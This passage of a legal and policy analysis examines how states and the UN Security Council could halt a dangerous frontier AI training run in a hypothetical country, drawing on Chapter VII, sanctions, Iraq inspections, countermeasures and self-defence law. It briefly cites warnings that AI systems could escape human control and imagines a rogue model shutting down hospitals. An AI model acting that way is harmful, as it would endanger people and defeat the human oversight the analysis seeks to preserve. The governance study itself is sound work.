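Having two groups would weaken the threat to X, because X could ask for Chinese chips if the American group refused to sell it any. The Chinese chips might be slower, but X could still do the run as planned with more time or more chips. Certification would work best against X if both groups recognised the same minimum standard and cut off any country that broke it.

### What company leaders proposed in 2026

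Three rival chief executives published plans for regulating frontier AI within five weeks of each other in summer 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body funded by the industry and supervised by the government. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum that would certify countries as well as companies.

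In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, his proposal of 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asks the United States to set up a body to test frontier AI models, and hopes that it will lead to shared international standards. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) made the proposal sound more international than it was. He bases the body on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model from any country would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

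The company in X could finish its run before this body saw the model, and it could ignore the body if it did not want American customers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* said it was unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval. Hassabis also wrote that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. This is the closest his plan comes to a freeze, but he did not explain what would happen to a developer that refused. In October, by then DeepMind's chair, he said that some kind of international standards body would eventually be needed, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*.

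In May, OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). After a lunch with G7 leaders in June, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, instead described a forum for "the different democratic countries". He hoped its standards would help ensure continued access to frontier models, as Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reported.

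In a Financial Times article on 1 July, Altman proposed a US-led forum that would make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). This is close to jurisdictional certification, except that excluded countries would lose access to leading models as well as markets. That could hurt a country whose businesses depend on American AI, but it would do little to a company training its own model, and might even bring that company customers who could no longer buy from OpenAI.

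Altman also has a commercial interest, since the forum would distribute what his company sells. Axios notes a wider worry that complicated certification would favour the largest developers, which already have the lawyers and technical staff for it. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments accept the companies' offer but include civil society in setting the standards and make them enforceable.

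On 21 September OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* repeated that the United States should lead. It called for common measurements, shared rules for reporting incidents, and national and international standards that complement each other. The standards would also cover AI systems that improve themselves, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026).

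After OpenAI's chief scientist called for shared measures of progress in an essay on 22 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it passed each threshold. They suggested measuring ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate perplexity throughout training, so such a limit could stop a training run partway through, which Hassabis's tests before release could not. But the developer would take the measurement, and X's regulator would have to be willing to check it.

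## What can be done when a state refuses

Suppose X's government knows about the training run and refuses to stop it. Other states can protest, but if X has not accepted a treaty on the subject, only the UN Security Council can give it a binding order. X promised in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions when it joined the UN, so such an order would satisfy the Lotus rule.

### Orders under Chapter VII

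The Council's power to compel a state comes from Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It then has several options:

- Under Article 40, it can call for provisional measures, which leave each side's legal claims as they were. A pause in the run while experts examined it would fit here.
- Under Article 41, it can order measures short of armed force, such as a trade ban or the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The wording dates from 1945, but it would cover a data centre's internet connection.
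- Under Article 42, if such measures are inadequate, it can take military action.

The Council has no army. The Charter calls for members to promise the Council troops in special agreements, but no state has ever signed one. Instead, the Council authorises willing states to act, as it did in November 1990, when it allowed them to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council can find one where there is no armed conflict, as it did in 2014 with the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. A closer precedent for AI is Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004 after the discovery that a Pakistani scientist, A. Q. Khan, had been selling nuclear technology abroad. It ordered every UN member to pass and enforce laws against private groups that try to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council could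 likewise order all states to forbid unlicensed training, without waiting for each of them to ratify a treaty. But many governments took years to pass even part of the legislation that Resolution 1540 required, and the Council never punished them for it.

*Aware but Unwired*, a paper from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, recommends that the UN Security Council clarify when AI could justify a finding under Article 39 of the UN Charter. It also argues that the Council already has most of the mechanisms it needs for AI, and that a new subsidiary body for AI would require a consensus that the permanent members do not have.

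### Who can block an order

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, an order under Chapter VII needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes, and none of the five permanent members may vote against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. When the Council tries to settle a dispute peacefully under Chapter VI, a member involved in the dispute must abstain. That rule does not apply to Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto an order against itself.

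Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto a resolution to pause a training run on its own territory, even if the other fourteen members voted for it. The United States could block action against a run in California, and China could block action against one in Hangzhou. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, and France, where Mistral is based, have the same power. The Council could therefore act only against a state that is not a permanent member and that no permanent member is willing to protect.

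Even an order that passes can lose its inspectors later. In March 2024, 13 members of the Security Council voted to renew the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions against North Korea, but Russia, which was using North Korean ammunition in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal. The sanctions stayed in force without the panel. If the Council created monitors for AI, it should give them a mandate with no end date. Removing them would then require a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

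No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly can only recommend sanctions. A new AI body could use different voting rules. A former OECD official, writing in IPS Journal in October 2026, points to the OECD's convention against bribery, whose members approve reports on each country by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block its own report. Such a rule would make it easier to find X non-compliant, but it would not make X obey.

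### The Council's AI briefing

On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They spoke amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The fourth speaker from outside government, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent" and told members that none of them could contain the threat alone.

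Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents. He did not ask the Council to order anyone to stop, and the governments didn't either, according to accounts of their speeches. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms, and that France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework. The United States opposed a global regulator. Its representative, Michael Kratsios, said governments should build their own expertise and share best practices.

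President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Washington would therefore presumably veto a stop order against an American company, and might also oppose one against X if the order set a precedent.

Members also disagreed about how far the Council should deal with AI. Many said its work should not encroach on other UN agencies that deal with AI, according to IPS Journal, which also criticized the Council's focus on peace and security for leaving out jobs, inequality and other social harms. That focus would matter less for a stop order, because a dangerous training run fits the Council's mandate better than other AI issues do. But the Council would have to make a formal finding of a threat, which requires more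 than a warning from an invited scientist.

The UN Security Council has discussed AI since 2023. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, four members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) backed a joint statement on 31 December 2025 that acknowledged serious risks from irresponsible use of AI. The statement does not bind any state, including the four that backed it.

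### Inspectors who could destroy weapons

The UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to destroy what they found, a power that the IAEA and the OPCW lack. Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 set the ceasefire terms after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would take possession of the weapons and destroy them or make them harmless. The IAEA would take custody of any nuclear material that Iraq could use in a bomb.

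UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. The IAEA removed Iraq's highly enriched uranium and had the main buildings of its bomb design centre at Al Atheer blown up.

The biological weapons took longer to find. Iraq denied having had a programme, but the inspectors traced its purchases of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria, and could not account for about 17 tonnes. Iraq's hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons, and in 1996 the inspectors supervised the demolition of Al-Hakam, a germ factory that Iraq had passed off as an animal-feed plant. Inspectors could look for unexplained chip purchases in much the same way.

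Iraq cooperated because it was under extreme pressure. It accepted the resolution after losing a war, and it could not freely sell its oil until the inspectors were satisfied. Even so, it repeatedly obstructed them. In September 1991 Iraqi officials held a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not hand over documents about the nuclear programme. The United States, Britain and France bombed Iraq in January 1993, partly because it had blocked UNSCOM's flights.

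In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. UNSCOM never returned. Soon afterwards, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership, which supported Iraq's complaints of spying. A successor body began inspections under a new resolution in November 2002 and destroyed about 70 missiles that exceeded the range limit. It withdrew in March 2003, days before the United States and Britain invaded.

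American investigators then found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present or proper records, so it could not later prove they were gone. A company that deleted its model in private would have the same problem, because nobody could prove that no copy survived. Inspectors would have to witness the deletion and have records of every earlier copy.

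A similar resolution on AI could let inspectors take the chips in X and delete the weights. But the embargo on Iraq caused ordinary Iraqis great hardship, and the inspections still took years. Governments imposed those terms on a country they had just defeated. They would find it much harder to impose them on X over a single data centre, and they could not impose them on the United States or China.

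### Freezing a company by name

The Council can also sanction people and companies instead of a whole country. Resolution 1267 of 1999 imposed sanctions on the Taliban, and later resolutions extended them to al-Qaeda. A committee of all 15 Council members keeps a list of names, and every state must freeze the assets of those listed without delay. Banks and national authorities do the freezing, as they do with Interpol's requests, but here the states have a legal duty to act.

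If the Council listed the company in X, Y would have to block its money, and a cloud provider in Y could no longer rent it chips. X would have the same duty, but its government is already refusing to act. The usual wording of a freeze is also poorly suited to a training run. The EU regulation that implemented the al-Qaeda list barred owners from using their assets "to obtain funds, goods or services". Selling access to a model would clearly break that rule, but training one on chips the company already owned might not, so the Council would have to prohibit the computing itself.

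The list's biggest legal setback came from a challenge by Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United States suspected of financing al-Qaeda. The committee listed him in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets within days. Kadi denied the accusation and went to court, but nobody gave him the evidence against him.

On 3 September 2008, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the authorities did not have to hear Kadi before the freeze, because a warning would have let him move his money. But it held that they should have told him their reasons soon afterwards and let him answer before a judge, and in nearly seven years they had done neither. The Court annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him, but left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct the fault. It did not claim the power to annul the UN listing.

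The EU sent Kadi a summary of the reasons for his listing and kept him on its own list. In 2013 the Court ruled for him again because the EU had not supported the accusations with evidence. The UN committee had already removed his name in October 2012, after an independent ombudsperson reviewed his case. The Security Council had created the ombudsperson's office in 2009, largely in response to such lawsuits. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends removing a person, the name comes off the list after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member takes the case to the Security Council.

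The 2008 judgment supports the seabed rule's order of freeze first, hearing afterwards. It also requires that the company be told the reasons and that judges be able to review them, which could be awkward if the evidence came from a spy or an intercepted message. If the Council provided no hearing, courts in Europe could annul the local measures while the UN order still bound the governments, which would then have to violate either the court ruling or the UN order. Kadi's name was on the UN list for 11 years, long enough for about forty runs like the one in X. A freeze that long could ruin even a company that eventually won its case.

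### Pressure without the Council

If a veto blocks the Security Council, other states can still deny the refusing state visas, aid, chips or access to their markets, unless they have promised otherwise in a treaty. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. States can use retorsion without anyone's permission, even if the refusing state has broken no rule, but it works slowly.

A countermeasure goes further, because it would be illegal if X had not broken the law first. For example, Y might suspend an air-traffic treaty with X or block money belonging to X's government. The UN's International Law Commission set out conditions for countermeasures in 2001, and courts treat most of them as established law:

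- X must have broken an obligation that it owes to Y.
- Y must aim to make X comply, and as far as possible it must choose steps that it can undo later.
- Y should first call on X to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- The response must be proportionate to the injury. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia had gone too far when Hungary abandoned a joint dam project and it responded by diverting most of the Danube's flow.
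- Countermeasures may not involve armed force or violate fundamental human rights.

If X has joined the AI treaty and protects the company, Y can easily point to a breach. If X never joined, Y must rely on another rule. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate AI, based partly on the right to life, which protects people from "arbitrary" killing, and considers whether deaths caused by AI would be proportionate to a legitimate aim. This is a reasonable reading of a state's duty to its own population, but Y would have to show that X owed the same duty to people in Y, and that a risk of death was enough to breach it.

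Y might have a stronger argument under a 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the court held Albania responsible because it must have known of the mines and gave no warning. The court said that states have a general duty not to knowingly let their territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. X knows about the run, but it is harder to establish that the run violates another state's rights before the model has harmed anyone.

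It is also unsettled whether states that have suffered no injury may take countermeasures, but governments increasingly act as if they may. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western states blocked about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, although Russia had not attacked them. Y could therefore expect some other states to join its countermeasures, but these might not be enough to change the refusing state's behavior, since Russia continued its war without the money.

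Y could also interfere with the run over a network. If X had breached the treaty, pausing the run remotely without damaging the chips might be a lawful countermeasure. The company could resume from its saved copies, which makes a freeze less secure but also easier to reverse, and so easier to justify under the rules on countermeasures. Deleting every copy would be much harder to defend. Many governments regard any such intrusion as a violation of sovereignty, while Britain has said that no separate rule on sovereignty forbids it. An operation that caused physical damage could also count as a use of force. A group of legal experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre agreed that the Stuxnet attack, which wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, was a use of force.

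Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) argues that, because private companies do much of the work, treaty designers should learn from the International Criminal Court as well as from weapons inspectors. A court could issue arrest warrants for the company's managers even if X protected them. But the Court has no police, and Mongolia, one of its members, hosted Vladimir Putin in September 2024 despite a warrant for his arrest. The Philippines did hand over its former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, nearly three years after he left office. A warrant might frighten managers who expected X's government to fall one day, but would be unlikely to stop a run within 100 days.

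### Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against other states. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which considers sabotage of China's AI effort, recognises only three exceptions: the affected state's consent, Security Council authorisation, and self-defence under Article 51 against an actual or imminent armed attack.

States might give consent in advance through a treaty. The African Union's founding treaty gives the union a right to intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the union approved 5,000 troops for Burundi and threatened to send them without the government's agreement. The government refused to admit them, and the leaders of the other member states dropped the plan the following month. X would probably withdraw its consent just as quickly, and it is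 doubtful whether consent from years earlier would then justify an attack.

Self-defence is the usual argument for striking a site before it becomes dangerous. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, shortly before Iraq was due to start it up. Israel said that Iraq wanted the reactor for nuclear weapons, and that it had to strike before the reactor was running because bombing it later would spread radiation over the city. Iraq replied that it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the IAEA's inspections.

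In Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's strike as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the IAEA's safeguards. It said Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel. Iraq's later secret programme was harder to find, and some historians believe the attack made Iraq's leaders more determined to get a bomb.

Governments have been less consistent since. The Council did not respond when Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the American attack on Iran in 2026 had neither the Council's authorisation nor a valid claim of self-defence. The United States can veto any Council resolution condemning that attack. This record makes a strike less risky for a powerful state, but a lack of condemnation does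 not make the strike legal.

### Could a training run count as an armed attack?

Advocates of early action argue that a government cannot wait for a superintelligence to attack, because by then it would be too late to respond. *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, which covers protective actions, cites Article 51 and argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Scher and colleagues explain that other agreements often leave threats of such action unstated, but they prefer to state theirs openly so that governments know what to expect and the treaty can limit abuse.

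AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that, between rival powers, trying to dominate the world through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage the project is self-defence. It quotes Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, who had called such threats "unilateral and coercive", and replies that the bid for dominance is the coercive act. It also predicts that norms will adapt to strategic realities, but that prediction fits poorly with a claim of self-defence under current law.

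The usual test for an imminent attack comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces from Canada burned an American steamer, the Caroline, that was supplying rebels. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run with 80 days left allows plenty of time for deliberation. Some governments now favour a looser test that lets a state use its last chance to prevent an attack. Y could argue that its last chance comes before the company finishes training, because the company might then copy the weights abroad. The Council rejected almost the same argument from Israel, which said it had bombed a reactor because it could not safely do so later.

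Y would also have to say who was attacking it. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, examines intention and causation, and both are hard to establish for a training run. The company in X wants to sell a product. Harm to Y would follow only if the model acquired dangerous abilities, somebody used it or lost control of it, and nobody stopped it in time. Y would have a much stronger case against a government that trained a model specifically to disable Y's defences. But preparing a weapon is still not the same as using it, and states routinely build missiles without their neighbours gaining a right to bomb the factories.

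Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises this gap on different grounds. He argues that the rules on starting and fighting wars neglect the peacetime development of military technology, including AI, even though designers' choices can shape how people later fight. He may well be right that the law needs rules for this period, but that would not justify stretching self-defence to cover it, because every state could then treat a rival's research as an attack.

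The argument changes once a model has done serious harm. In October 2026, Future of Citizenship asked in *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. If a model running in state X shut down hospitals in state Y and killed patients, Y could plausibly call this an armed attack, at least if X's government had directed it. If nobody had directed the model, Y would have to rely on the disputed view that a state may act against attackers abroad when the state hosting them is unwilling or unable to stop them. The United States used that view to justify its 2014 strikes on Islamic State in Syria. X could undermine Y's argument by cutting the model's power itself.

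Under Article 39, the Security Council can treat an unfinished training run as a threat to the peace without calling it an attack or proving that anyone intended harm. This is the strongest legal case for acting against a dangerous run, but any permanent member can veto the action.

Even a state with a valid claim of self-defence may attack only military objectives under the laws of war. A military objective must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage. After strikes on Amazon Web Services data centres, ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) noted that a commercial data centre is not obviously military, but may become easier to classify as a target when armies run AI on it. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* asks whether governments and companies should keep military and civilian computing physically apart, and whether data itself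 can be a lawful target.

The company's data centre has no military customers, so bombing it would probably be unlawful even during a war. If X's army also used the building, an attacker would still have to weigh the harm to civilians, including any hospitals that relied on the data centre. Any copies of the model stored at other sites would survive.
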